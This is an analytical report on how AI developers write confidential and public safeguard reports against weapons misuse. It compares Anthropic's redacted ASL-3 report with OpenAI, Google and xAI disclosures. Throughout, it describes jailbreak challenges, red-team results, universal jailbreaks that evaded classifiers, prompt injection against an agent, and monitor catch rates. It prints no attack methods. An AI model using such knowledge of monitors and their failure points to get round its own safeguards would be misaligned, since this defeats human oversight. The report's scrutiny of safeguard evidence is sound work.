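# Confidential safeguard reports and public summaries of frontier AI protections

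## What a safeguard report is and which versions of it exist

A safeguard report is a document in which the developer of an AI model argues, with evidence, that its protections against misuse are sufficient. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both committed to writing such reports for models that could do grave harm if misused. The full version stays inside the company or goes to a few chosen readers. The public version is a redacted copy, a summary, or a section of the system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. Outsiders therefore have to judge the protections using only the information the developer chose to publish.

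### Misuse safeguards

A misuse safeguard is a measure that stops people from getting harmful help from a model. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, defines the term slightly more narrowly, as technical interventions that prevent users "eliciting harmful information or actions from models". Developers' lists also include checks on customers, which need not be technical.

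Refusal training teaches the model to decline dangerous requests. A classifier is a separate model that reads prompts and answers and blocks or flags the dangerous ones. With account monitoring, the developer searches traffic afterwards for signs that someone has got past these defences, and can then act against that user. User vetting means checking who a customer is before giving them a less restricted version, which a vaccine laboratory might need. A jailbreak bounty pays outsiders to report jailbreaks, which are ways to get round the safeguards. Developers worry most about a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer most forbidden questions in a field.

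Developers combine these measures in layers. In an October 2024 outline that is still on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) described four: access controls, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring classifiers, and a procedure for detecting and patching jailbreaks. Real-time classifiers must be fast because they score an answer while the model is still producing it. Monitoring can take longer, so an inexpensive model can scan the traffic and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one. Because one layer can fail without the whole system failing, a safeguard report has to address the layers both individually and together.

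Chemical and biological weapons are the main case in these documents. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, sets five criteria for tracking a risk closely. There must be a plausible route to harm and a way to measure the capability. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It must also be beyond the reach of existing tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI judges that biological and chemical weapons meet all five criteria, and it puts biology first because the potential severity is higher.

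The worry is largely about beginners. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold when it can give meaningful help to someone with only a basic technical background who wants to create a known biological or chemical threat. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company's rules on when a model needs stronger protection, is based on a similar concern that such a model could greatly increase the number of people able to do this kind of damage, with no clear reason to expect defences to improve at the same pace. OpenAI leaves nuclear weapons for further research because fissile material is hard to obtain and much of the necessary knowledge is classified. Cyberattacks are the other large misuse case, and the AI Security Institute groups them with chemistry and biology as areas where the harm could be particularly large.

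### What the report has to argue

In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each set out what a safeguard report must contain. Their lists differ in wording, but both require a description of the threat, the measures against it, evidence that the measures work, and a judgment that they are enough.

Anthropic groups its requirements into numbered tiers of protection called AI Safety Levels. The third tier, ASL-3, applies once Anthropic cannot rule out that a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic must satisfy seven criteria to show that its safeguards against misuse meet this tier. It must make a compelling case that it has mapped the ways an adversary could misuse the system. It must build several layers of defence and show through red-teaming (attacks by testers who play the adversary) that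 realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get consistent, seriously useful help. It must also show that it would find and fix a jailbreak quickly, and state in advance what evidence would indicate that the system is still within the accepted range of risk. The last two criteria cover customers with looser safeguards and copies of the model that run in a partner's environment.

OpenAI asks for less detail on method. Its staff list the ways severe harm could occur, match each one to the safeguards against it, and report how effective those safeguards are. They then assess the remaining risk and note any limitations in the information. A separate capabilities report covers what the model can do.

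Neither company fixes a number that every set of safeguards must reach. OpenAI's staff choose an efficacy threshold for each safeguard as they go. Anthropic deliberately leaves open how many hours red-teamers should spend and what counts as a pass, because it thinks the right answers depend on how good the monitoring is and how fast the company can respond. The verdict on a set of safeguards therefore depends on the reasoning that connects the test results to the threat.

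Suppose a classifier stops 94% of dangerous questions and each attempt is independent. An attacker who needs only one answer and asks thirty times has a chance of 1 − 0.94³⁰, or about 84%, of getting at least one question through. If the attacker instead needs thirty different answers and has one try at each, there is practically no chance of getting them all. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) depends on an assumption closer to the second case, that an attacker needs dozens of answers over weeks or months. Real attempts are not independent, however. A universal jailbreak that works once will probably work again, which is why so much of the testing goes into looking for one.

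Britain's AI Security Institute has tried to make this kind of reasoning more orderly. *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* gives five principles that form a step-by-step plan for testing safeguards. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* adds a worked example of a safety case, a structured argument from test results to a deployment decision.

### One finding in several versions

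A safeguard report exists to record findings like those in this invented example. A developer writes 500 dangerous questions about producing a pathogen and runs them through its classifier, which blocks 470 and misses 30. Of the 30 misses, 22 are among the 40 questions about one laboratory step. The classifier blocked 45% of the questions about that step, compared with 98% of the rest. Engineers retrain the classifier, and in a second test it misses 3 of 40 new questions about the same step.

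The full version contains the questions, the name of the step, the answers that got through, the repair, the second test, and an argument that the remaining misses are tolerable. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the report goes first to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy. They decide whether the safeguards suffice. If they go ahead, they must share the report with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. At OpenAI, the report goes first to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of the company's leaders. The group makes a recommendation, which top management accepts or rejects.

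A version for selected readers might give the counts and the result of the second test and disclose that one step is weak, but omit the step's name and the text of the questions. The reader could be a government institute, an outside expert or an employee. Anthropic provided for a minimally redacted version for some of its staff and a summary, with highly sensitive information removed, for staff with ordinary clearance. OpenAI's employees may also ask for a summary, within limits. A single report can therefore exist in four or five forms, and most of the company's employees never see the fullest one.

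For the public version the developer can remove detail in four ways. A redaction is a removal that the text marks, so that readers know something is missing. An unmarked omission leaves no sign that the material exists. A summary replaces the detail with a general description, and aggregation merges many separate results into one figure. Applied to the invented finding, they might look like this:

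| Way of removing detail | What the public version might contain | What a reader can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | "The classifier missed 30 of 500 questions, most of them about [redacted]." | There is a weak spot, and the developer has chosen not to name it |
| Unmarked omission | An account of other tests, with no mention of this one | Nothing; for all the reader knows, the test never took place |
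| Summary | "Testing revealed some gaps, which we have since addressed." | There were gaps, of unknown number and size |
| Aggregation | "The classifier blocked 94% of 500 dangerous questions." | The average, without the 45% on one step |

The aggregated sentence needs the closest scrutiny because it is true, includes a number and looks complete, yet leaves out the only part of the result that an attacker could use and a critic would ask about. The redacted sentence gives the same overall result, 30 misses in 500, and also shows that most of the misses concern a single subject.

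In practice the four overlap. Every summary leaves things out, and the label "summary" indicates this without identifying what is missing. A general notice at the front of a document does much the same. Anthropic opened its 2025 report with such a notice but also marked some gaps where they occur, for example by labelling the details of its threat models "internal only", so readers of that entry know precisely what is missing.

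The policies let developers decide what to leave out of the published version. OpenAI reserved the right to publish results and safeguards "redacted or summarized where necessary", and Anthropic promised summaries without "sensitive details". Neither clause requires the company to mark what it removed. A developer may also publish two accounts of the same safeguards. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it published the redacted report on its misuse safeguards and a companion report that covered both those safeguards and its protection of the model against theft.

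### Where the practice came from

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. The policy was a public promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The company credits METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, with introducing the general framework. According to the policy's change log, Anthropic added the safeguard report in version 2.0, on 15 October 2024, and in the same revision stopped prescribing particular safeguards for ASL-3 and began to prescribe the result they must achieve. These changes are related, because once a policy no longer lists the measures, someone has to argue that the ones the company chose are good enough.

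Between those two versions, on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies accepted the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) at a summit in Seoul. They included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. The commitments are voluntary, and more companies had joined by February 2025. In the plain-text copy from AGORA (2024), an online collection of AI policy documents, the seventh commitment is that the companies will be publicly transparent about how they carry out the first six, which include assessing how well their safeguards work.

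There are two exceptions. A company may withhold information if publishing it "would increase risk", or if it would "divulge sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". The wording is ambiguous about whether "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit" applies to both exceptions or only the second. If it applies to both, a company must weigh the risk of publishing against the benefit. If it applies only to the second, even a slight increase in risk justifies withholding information. The text names nobody other than the company to decide which reading is correct. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* described the promise of public transparency as limited by these exceptions.

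The second sentence of the same commitment already includes the idea of a version for selected readers. Companies "should still share" the more detailed information with "trusted actors", including their home governments or a body those governments appoint, "as appropriate". The commitments define home governments as those of the countries where the companies have their headquarters, but they don't define trusted actors or specify how much more these actors should get.

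OpenAI adopted the safeguard report in April 2025 and acknowledged in a footnote that the practice parallels Anthropic's. Both companies have since moved on from the 2025 texts. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy around Risk Reports, which quantify risk across all the models it has deployed. The July 2026 edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a section on publication and redactions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that under the new rules an independent third party reviews the report on a "highly capable" model if Anthropic deems the report "significantly redacted". OpenAI's framework may soon change as well. In August, Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company was revising it after a model named Astra neared the framework's critical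 threshold for cyber capabilities.

In all these arrangements, the company makes the first decision about what the public may read, and under Anthropic's new rules it also judges whether it has cut enough to require a reviewer. A developer could truthfully report that its classifier caught 94% of 500 dangerous questions whether the 30 misses were scattered over every topic or included more than half the questions about one step. Withheld information matters if it is material, meaning that it would change a reader's conclusion about the risk, but readers cannot judge that without seeing it. How much can an outsider conclude from the public version alone, and how much has to come from somebody who has read the full one?

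## What Anthropic's redacted 2025 report shows and withholds

The public version of Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* is 25 pages long and was released with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It contains a lot of evidence, some of it unflattering to the company. Outsiders can check some of its claims against the published numbers, but they have nothing to check others against, including those most directly related to the danger.

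### The ASL-3 standard

ASL-3 has two sets of requirements. The Deployment Standard covers misuse by people who have access to a model. The Security Standard covers theft of the model's weights, the trained numbers that a thief could use to run a copy without safeguards. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) is the companion report on both standards.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) defines the threshold for weapons by how much further a would-be attacker could get with full access to the model than with the online resources available in 2023. The company assumes the attacker has funding and up to a year to work, but starts with no specialist knowledge.

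Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 crossed this threshold when it announced the protections, which Crouse's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (2025) dates to 22 May 2025. The model did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some weapons-related tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from anything they had tried. Anthropic could not rule out the need for ASL-3, so it applied the standard as a precaution and kept the option of returning to weaker protections.

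The policy requires safeguards that make the company "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic did not quantify this standard because it thought nobody could yet base a number on real-world statistics. It interpreted the standard as requiring it to identify the most likely ways AI could help someone obtain and use a weapon, and to put significant obstacles in the way. It acknowledged that others might read the standard more strictly, as covering unlikely routes too or as demanding safeguards that never fail, and explained why it rejected those readings. Anthropic therefore wrote the standard, interpreted it, and judged whether it had met it. But it did so openly, so readers who prefer a stricter reading can see that the report does not try to satisfy it. In its announcement, *Activating ASL3 protections*, Anthropic called the question of which measures to apply "far from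 solved".

### What Anthropic removed, and on what grounds

The notice at the front of the report gives three grounds for removing material: it is proprietary, it could help attackers, or it is a preliminary analysis that the company is still refining. The first ground protects commercial interests and the second protects public safety. The third is harder to classify, because an unfinished analysis need not be commercially valuable or dangerous. It may also contain the doubts that a critic would most like to read. A company does have a fair reason not to publish figures it may soon have to correct. But Anthropic published one analysis under the heading "Preliminary Results", so being unfinished was not enough on its own to keep an analysis out.

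The notice does not link the reasons for redaction to particular redactions. The report marks only two redactions where they occur, both in an appendix on the policy's criteria. Elsewhere, a reader cannot tell whether Anthropic removed something or never studied it.

The table lists the main claims. The evidence for them varies widely, from a week of public attacks to only an expectation.

| Claim | Evidence shown | What a reader cannot check |
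|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks take skill and time to find | In a public challenge, 339 people passed the first question and four answered all eight, after 50 hours on average | How the deployed classifiers would have done; the challenge used earlier ones |
| The classifiers cover dangerous biology | They blocked 64.6% of WMDP, 72.3% of VCT and 100% of an internal trial | The questions in the internal trial, and how many there were |
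| The new classifiers resist known attacks better than the old ones | They blocked 98.3% of attacks from an earlier bounty, against 93.1% for the previous system | The attacks, their number, and whether any were in the training data |
| Jailbroken answers are worse than those of an unguarded model | Scores from the challenge, and a 24-person trial of one jailbreak | Whether stronger jailbreaks have the same drawback |
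| Anthropic can repair the classifiers quickly | Retraining cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53% | How long repairs to the live system took |
| Strong public jailbreaks will exist on one day in 5 to 10, or less | A list of reasons, without a calculation | How often Anthropic expected new jailbreaks to appear |
| Attackers need help over weeks or months | The names of the experts consulted, and a summary | The threat models and what the experts advised |

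### The public challenge

Anthropic ran the challenge from 3 to 10 February 2025. It posted eight questions about chemical weapons and invited the public to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer them despite its classifiers. An automated grader assessed whether each answer contained enough detail. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the research paper on the method, includes instructions for such a grader, which checks whether an answer covers a minimum number of topics from an expected list and whether it offers concrete steps.

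The fastest of the four people who got through all eight questions needed about 33 hours. The count of 339 excludes anyone who failed the first question, so the success rate among everyone who tried was at most 1.2%. Anthropic's web account of the challenge, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), adds that the participants spent about 3,700 hours in total and that nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days. There, Anthropic accepted only one of the four successes as a universal jailbreak and judged a second to be borderline. The safeguards report counts all four without this distinction, which is less flattering to Anthropic.

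Conditions in the challenge helped the attackers. They learned immediately from the grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to find out by trying to follow it. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it would patch them in normal service.

The 50-hour average is hard to apply to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic states that the older classifiers it tested were not the ones it deployed. The deployed ones were smaller and tuned to block fewer harmless requests, so they might be easier to beat. Anthropic adds that some questions are easier to jailbreak than others and that attackers will adapt. Another mismatch is visible only when the two reports are compared. The challenge was about chemical weapons, but Anthropic disclosed in a footnote to the companion report that the classifiers on Claude Opus 4 initially covered only biological weapons.

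Anthropic also cites an earlier study in which invited testers spent more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. The safeguards report gives the number of people invited (405), while the web account gives the number who actively took part (183). Willison (2025) objected to the study's goal on his weblog because he thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal "concerning gaps" in the protection. Whether he is right depends on how many answers an attacker needs. Anthropic believes an attacker needs most of them, but counting jailbreaks can't settle that claim about the threat.

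Because Anthropic published the full set of scores, readers can check its statement that a model without safeguards scored "consistently much higher" than the jailbroken answers. On the second question, the model without safeguards scored lower, averaging 4.4 points against 4.8 for the jailbroken answers. Over all eight questions, the jailbroken answers earned about 69% of the other model's total. Even that gap probably overstates how much jailbreaking lowers the quality of an answer because, as Anthropic points out, participants moved on as soon as they had a passing score.

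### Tests of the classifiers Anthropic meant to release

Anthropic relied mainly on automated tests for the release candidates, the versions it was preparing to deploy. It ran three sets of questions through the classifiers and counted a success when they blocked either the question or the model's answer. Researchers use two of the sets, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) and the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), to measure hazardous knowledge. The third set came from Anthropic's own trial on planning "an attack of concern".

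The low rates on the first two sets are less alarming than they look because, according to Anthropic, neither set includes the questions most directly related to its threat model. A public list of the exact questions a beginner would need to answer to build a weapon would be an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information, since it would show attackers what they need to find out. WMDP tests related knowledge instead, and VCT leaves out some clearly hazardous material. Some of the remaining questions may be ordinary science that a good classifier should let through, and a classifier that blocked them all might be useless to biologists. But Anthropic does not break down the 35.4% of WMDP that its classifiers let through, so readers cannot tell how much of it was harmless.

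The internal trial's questions are much closer to the real danger, which is why they are secret. Its perfect score is therefore the most relevant of the three figures and the hardest to check. Anthropic could have helped readers interpret the score by publishing the number of questions, without revealing the questions themselves. If the classifiers blocked all of 30 independently chosen questions, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 3,000 questions, the limit would be about 0.1%.

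In one of two further tests using disguised questions, Anthropic applied known jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology questions to produce 10,000 examples. The classifiers blocked 99.7% of them, and about 30 got through. The examples cover a wide range of disguises but a much narrower range of subjects, because they all derive from the same 25 questions.

The other test used successful attacks from an earlier bounty. The improvement from 93.1% to 98.3% means the new system missed about a quarter as many attacks as the old one, which is good evidence of progress against those attacks. But people attacking the new classifiers would look for new weaknesses, and Anthropic does not state whether it had trained the classifiers on any of the test attacks.

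Attacks by people are better evidence on that point, but the public version omits the number of testers, hours and successful jailbreaks. Anthropic reports that its bounty and other testing found "several" jailbreaking methods, that most of them produced badly degraded answers, and that it had effective fixes for the weaknesses.

Figures of this kind came out in January 2026, when Cunningham, Wei and colleagues published *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They tested what they call a last-generation system and found 13 serious vulnerabilities, each of which produced sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. Four worked on all eight, after 27 hours of work on average. The system guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had used in its bounty before the launch of Claude Opus 4. They do not say whether it was the system that Anthropic launched in May 2025, and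 the results may not have existed by then. Totals and hours help an attacker very little, so the risk of misuse is a weak reason for leaving them out of a safeguard report.

### Degraded answers and quick repairs

Anthropic argues that attackers who get past the classifiers will get poor answers and that the weakness they exploited will not last. It does not claim that the classifiers will stop every attacker.

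To test the quality of the answers, Anthropic recruited 24 people with scientific or technical backgrounds but no experience in biology. They had up to 16 hours to write a plan for acquiring an infectious virus. Eight could use only internet search, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had a model with safeguards and a tool that applied an expert tester's jailbreak. Biosecurity specialists graded the plans. The group using the model without safeguards did significantly better than the other two groups, which showed no statistically significant difference from each other.

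With eight people in each group, an ordinary statistical test would reliably detect only a very large difference, around one and a half times the typical spread between individuals. The trial therefore can't show that the jailbreak gave no help. It does support the narrower conclusion that the jailbreak was much less useful than an unguarded model, since that difference was large enough to show up even in a small trial. The jailbreak group also had an extra day, because of technical problems, and still did worse. Anthropic warns against assuming the result holds for all jailbreaks.

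The evidence on repairs comes from about 16,000 prompts that testers had written in the earlier study. Anthropic divided them by date, trained a classifier on variations of the older half and tested it on the newer half. This design is sensible because it imitates the real problem of using past attacks to stop future ones. The new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes to build and one to two hours to evaluate, though deploying it could take days. Anthropic also published the repair's effect on false alarms, which rose from 17.9% to 21.5% on a set of advanced biology questions. The company expects some future attacks to evade this kind of repair altogether.

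### The estimate of one day in 5 to 10

Anthropic used all of this to estimate that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on one day in 5 to 10, or less often. At the upper end, that is about 73 days a year.

The share of days depends on how often a new jailbreak becomes public and how long each one lasts. If a repair takes five days on average, one new jailbreak every 25 to 50 days would produce Anthropic's range. If it takes ten days, one every 50 to 100 days would. Anthropic wrote that it could often make its faster repairs within 1 to 10 days, but it gave no expected rate of new jailbreaks. Outsiders can therefore work out which conditions would produce the estimate, but not how the company arrived at it.

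How reassuring the estimate is depends on the threat model. If a beginner needs advice throughout a project lasting months, as experiments fail and new problems come up, losing access on most days would be a serious obstacle. But if the same person could collect a few dozen answers in one afternoon and work from them for the rest of the year, a single day of access might be enough. Anthropic raises this possibility. It considers sustained advice far more useful to an attacker and provisionally excludes short interactions from its main analysis, though it says it cannot be confident about them. It also concedes its protection is weaker against threats that need only a little guidance.

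The estimate leaves out jailbreaks that an attacker keeps private. Anthropic thinks these are unlikely to matter because the attacker would have to stay ahead of everyone seeking its bounties, which then paid up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak. This argument about incentives is plausible, but no data supports it yet. The company treats periods when the output classifiers fail and harmful answers get through as somewhat worse than periods when a universal jailbreak is available. It expected such failures to be rare but later discovered unprotected traffic.

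### Criteria with answers only in internal documents

An appendix has an entry for each of the policy's seven criteria. For four, Anthropic refers the reader to named sections of the public version. For the requirement of several layers of defence, it describes the measures in the appendix. For threat modelling and third-party environments, it refers only to documents the public cannot see.

The policy requires a compelling case on threat modelling, but the appendix has only one sentence on it, that the details are "internal only". The main text summarises the conclusion and the assumption about sustained help, and it names Deloitte, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and a workshop held by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, as sources of advice. It leaves out which routes to a weapon Anthropic considered and why it thought some more likely than others.

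In the companion report, Anthropic explains that it withheld these details to avoid "inadvertently increasing the likelihood of attempted misuse". This concern is reasonable, since a ranking of the most promising routes would help someone who wanted to misuse the model. But withholding the details also makes it harder for outsiders to criticize the assumption on which the whole argument depends. Under its policy, Anthropic planned to share its list of worrying weapons-related capabilities with government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum. That would show informed outsiders part of the threat model, although receiving the list is much less than testing the case for it.

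In the appendix, Anthropic says it has documented its answer about third-party environments, the partners' systems that run copies of the model, but has not shared it "for confidentiality reasons". It does not say whose confidentiality is at stake. Anthropic was nevertheless able to publish a short summary in the companion report, where it writes that the classifiers are consistent across environments and that monitoring and rapid repair operate in all of them, with "some technical implementation differences". It remains unknown what these differences are and whether any of them weakens the protection.

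The policy calls for evidence specified in advance, and Anthropic lists what it will watch, such as leaked credentials, publicly available jailbreaks and the number of people active in its bounty programme. If it learns of a change that could materially weaken its argument, the Responsible Scaling Officer will investigate and take corrective action within 30 days. Apart from the estimate of one day in 5 to 10, which the company presents as an expectation and not a limit, the public version gives no level at which any of these measures would count as outside the accepted range of risk, and no redaction marks the omission. The full version may contain such levels, or Anthropic may never have set them. An external reviewer with access to the full version could confirm in a sentence whether it contains them.

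## What OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI published about their safeguards in 2025

In 2025, none of Anthropic's main competitors published a close equivalent of its redacted report. OpenAI summarised its safeguard reports in its system cards and gave test results for most layers of protection. Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, published far more about what its models could do than about how well it had protected them. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 without a system card and published one the following month.

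### OpenAI's summaries of an internal report

In April 2025, OpenAI promised in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* to keep publishing its findings with each frontier model. The framework itself requires OpenAI to describe the tests it ran and explain why it is releasing the model. Once a model passes the High threshold, OpenAI must also include information about the safeguards.

The first model to pass was ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that browses the web, runs code and carries out tasks for the user. OpenAI published the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) at launch on 17 July. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Classifies ChatGPT Agent as High Bio-Risk* (2025), OpenAI had never before given a model a High rating for biological risk. The company had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a beginner cause severe biological harm, but it applied the safeguards as a precaution,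 as Anthropic had done two months earlier.

OpenAI calls the part of the card on biological and chemical safeguards "a public summary of our internal Safeguards Report". It says the internal report has further details unsuitable for publication, "such as information potentially useful to attackers". OpenAI may have other reasons for withholding details, but it gives none. The Safety Advisory Group relied on the internal report when it judged the safeguards sufficient, but readers of the summary can't see where the cuts are. OpenAI is more specific about prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page that the agent will read. It says it left out the details of the attacks to avoid giving future attackers a roadmap.

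OpenAI published more of its threat model than Anthropic had. It named two routes to harm: beginners making known biological threats, and experts making or modifying them. Its staff and outside specialists mapped how someone might obtain or modify a known respiratory virus and collected dozens of techniques for the different stages. They called a step critical if failing at it would stop or badly delay an attacker, several kinds of attacker would need to take it, and AI would play a central part in completing it. OpenAI did not publish the list of steps. It concluded that an attacker would have to keep questioning the model for weeks or months. Anthropic's argument depends on the same assumption, but both companies consulted SecureBio, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent analyses would be.

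### How well the layers worked in ChatGPT agent

ChatGPT agent has three safeguards meant to keep dangerous answers from reaching users. First, OpenAI trained the model to refuse all help with weapons and to give no detailed, practical help on dual-use topics, which are areas of science with both peaceful and harmful applications. Second, a fast classifier flags anything about biology and sends it to the third safeguard, a slower reasoning model that checks whether the answer is safe to show. This two-stage check covers all of the agent's traffic. OpenAI also reviews accounts, bans users who seek biological weapons, pays selected researchers to report universal jailbreaks, and patches the ones it learns about.

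| Layer | Test material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Hard questions from testers with doctorates relevant to biosafety | 87.9% of answers safe |
| Refusal training | Risky questions resembling real traffic | 96.9% of answers safe |
| Biology classifier | Material resembling real traffic | Caught 96.0% of biology; 73.7% of what it flagged was biology |
| Reasoning monitor | Hard examples, including attacks that beat an earlier version | Caught 83.8% of dangerous content; 64.7% of what it flagged was dangerous |

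OpenAI gives no figure for the three barriers together, and readers can't reliably calculate one. The monitor checks only what the classifier passes on, so the pair would catch about 80% of dangerous answers if both rates applied to the same material (0.960 × 0.838). Refusal training would already have prevented dangerous answers to most of the hard questions, so about 2.4% of those questions would still get one (0.121 × 0.196). But the true share could be well above or below 2.4%, because OpenAI measured each layer on different examples, and a question that gets past refusal training may also be more likely to get past the monitor.

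OpenAI says it set the biology classifier to catch at least 95% of biology content, but it doesn't disclose an efficacy threshold for the monitor or the number of test examples. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether 83.8% was a pass, or how much the figure might change in a second test.

Sixteen testers with relevant doctorates also attacked the system as a whole. They made 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal thresholds for biological risk. In each case OpenAI either fixed the problem or decided on review that the content was allowed. It does not say how many were real failures and how many were harmless answers scored too strictly, so readers cannot judge how serious the result was. Publishing those numbers would not help an attacker.

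Outside testers found more serious weaknesses. FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests AI safeguards, spent 40 hours on the agent and found three ways past some of the layers. It warned that the system relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and use of tools, which could become a single point of failure. However, it found the agent more resistant than comparable models. Britain's AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing, all of which worked on early versions of the product. OpenAI patched them, but when it published the card, it had not yet given the institute the updated system to test.

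*ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that after these repairs nobody can tell how hard the next weakness would be to find. The best evidence would be how many hours skilled testers needed to break the repaired system, and OpenAI had no such figure from the institute to publish.

OpenAI also ran a trial with people who had no background in biology. They took one-hour quizzes about producing abrin or anthrax, using ordinary internet resources for one quiz and ChatGPT agent for the other. The average score on abrin was 44.7% without the agent and 50.5% with it. The average score on anthrax was 37.8% without the agent and 36.9% with it. OpenAI found no sign of a large improvement, which it defined as more than 0.6 times the typical spread between individuals.

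That conclusion is reasonable, because the test's p-values of 0.95 and 0.99 are high enough to suggest that the improvement was below the benchmark. A smaller improvement is still quite possible, since the margins of error on the abrin scores run from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 15. Later in the card, OpenAI makes the stronger claim that novices "were unable to gain significant uplift", and cites it as evidence against a different danger, that someone could piece together a weapon from many answers that look harmless individually. A one-hour quiz is weak evidence about that danger, particularly as OpenAI expects a real attacker to need weeks or months.

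### GPT-5 and evidence from an earlier product

OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 again describes its safeguards section as a public summary of an internal report. OpenAI reused the classifier and monitor from ChatGPT agent without testing them further, and reprinted the earlier figures. It had anticipated this in its framework, where it expected most releases to need few new safeguards or stress tests.

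OpenAI compared GPT-5 with an older model, o3, which also makes GPT-5's refusal training look better than a comparison with ChatGPT agent would. On risky questions resembling real traffic, the main GPT-5 reasoning model gave safe answers 95.7% of the time, and o3 did 89.9% of the time. ChatGPT agent had scored 96.9% on what OpenAI describes as the same test. The drop from ChatGPT agent to GPT-5 is small, but readers have to check both models' system cards to notice it.

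Reusing a monitor makes sense if the new model's answers and users resemble the old model's. But GPT-5 was the first model with a High rating that OpenAI sold through its API, which lets other companies build a model into their own products. An attacker might therefore be a user of one of those products. OpenAI introduced an identifier that developers can attach to each of their users, and warned that, after repeated dangerous requests, it might cut off developers who declined to use it.

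OpenAI collected new evidence on attacks made through its API. Nineteen testers with biology doctorates worked for about 380 hours and reported 46 possible jailbreaks. OpenAI judged that three of these contained information of practical use for developing a weapon and that its monitor would have blocked all three. In a larger exercise on a platform run by Gray Swan, testers made 28,367 attempts, of which 277 (0.98%) succeeded. OpenAI reviewed 60 examples from the successful attacks and found that the monitor would have blocked 58 and that the other two were grading errors.

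These results are better than the monitor's 83.8% on examples chosen to be difficult. But the AI Security Institute found a jailbreak that evaded every layer, and OpenAI was still patching it when it published the card. The company argued that anyone developing such an attack would trigger many alerts and eventually lose their account. It disclosed that the jailbreak existed, who found it and how far it reached, but didn't publish the method.

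### Google's late model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card. A spokesperson said on 2 April that one was "forthcoming", but Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reported a week later that it had still not appeared. Google published its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, three weeks after the public could first use the model. The card was six pages long, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025).

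In the first version of the model card, Google promised separate reports on dangerous capabilities, "including one coming soon". The 9 May version no longer had this promise in its introduction, and instead had a note that model cards might change from time to time. A timeline in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, by the campaign group PauseAI, also lists a 28 April revision, in which Google mentioned outside testers for the first time but did not name them.

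In August, a group of British lawmakers accused Google of a "failure to honour" its promises from the Seoul summit. Google told TIME that it was keeping those promises and that outside testers, including the AI Security Institute, had checked the model. The Seoul commitments call for public transparency but set no deadline, so it is debatable whether publishing a card late breaks them. During the three-week delay, anyone could try to misuse the model, but outsiders had no account of its safeguards to examine. Fortune also noted that OpenAI had published the card for its Deep Research product weeks after launch.

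### Deep Think and a changed verdict

Google published its next major model card, *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), on time on 1 August, and Willison quoted from it that day. Deep Think is a version of Gemini that spends more time reasoning before it answers. The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks* reported that the model might have reached an early-warning threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google uses these thresholds to flag models that may be approaching a Critical Capability Level, at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless the company adds protections.

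Three months later, Google DeepMind wrote in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) that "subsequent analysis confirmed" that the older model, Deep Think, had not reached the critical level itself, a possibility Google had at first been unable to rule out. Google may well be right, but it gives this conclusion in a single sentence, without describing the analysis or marking anything as withheld.

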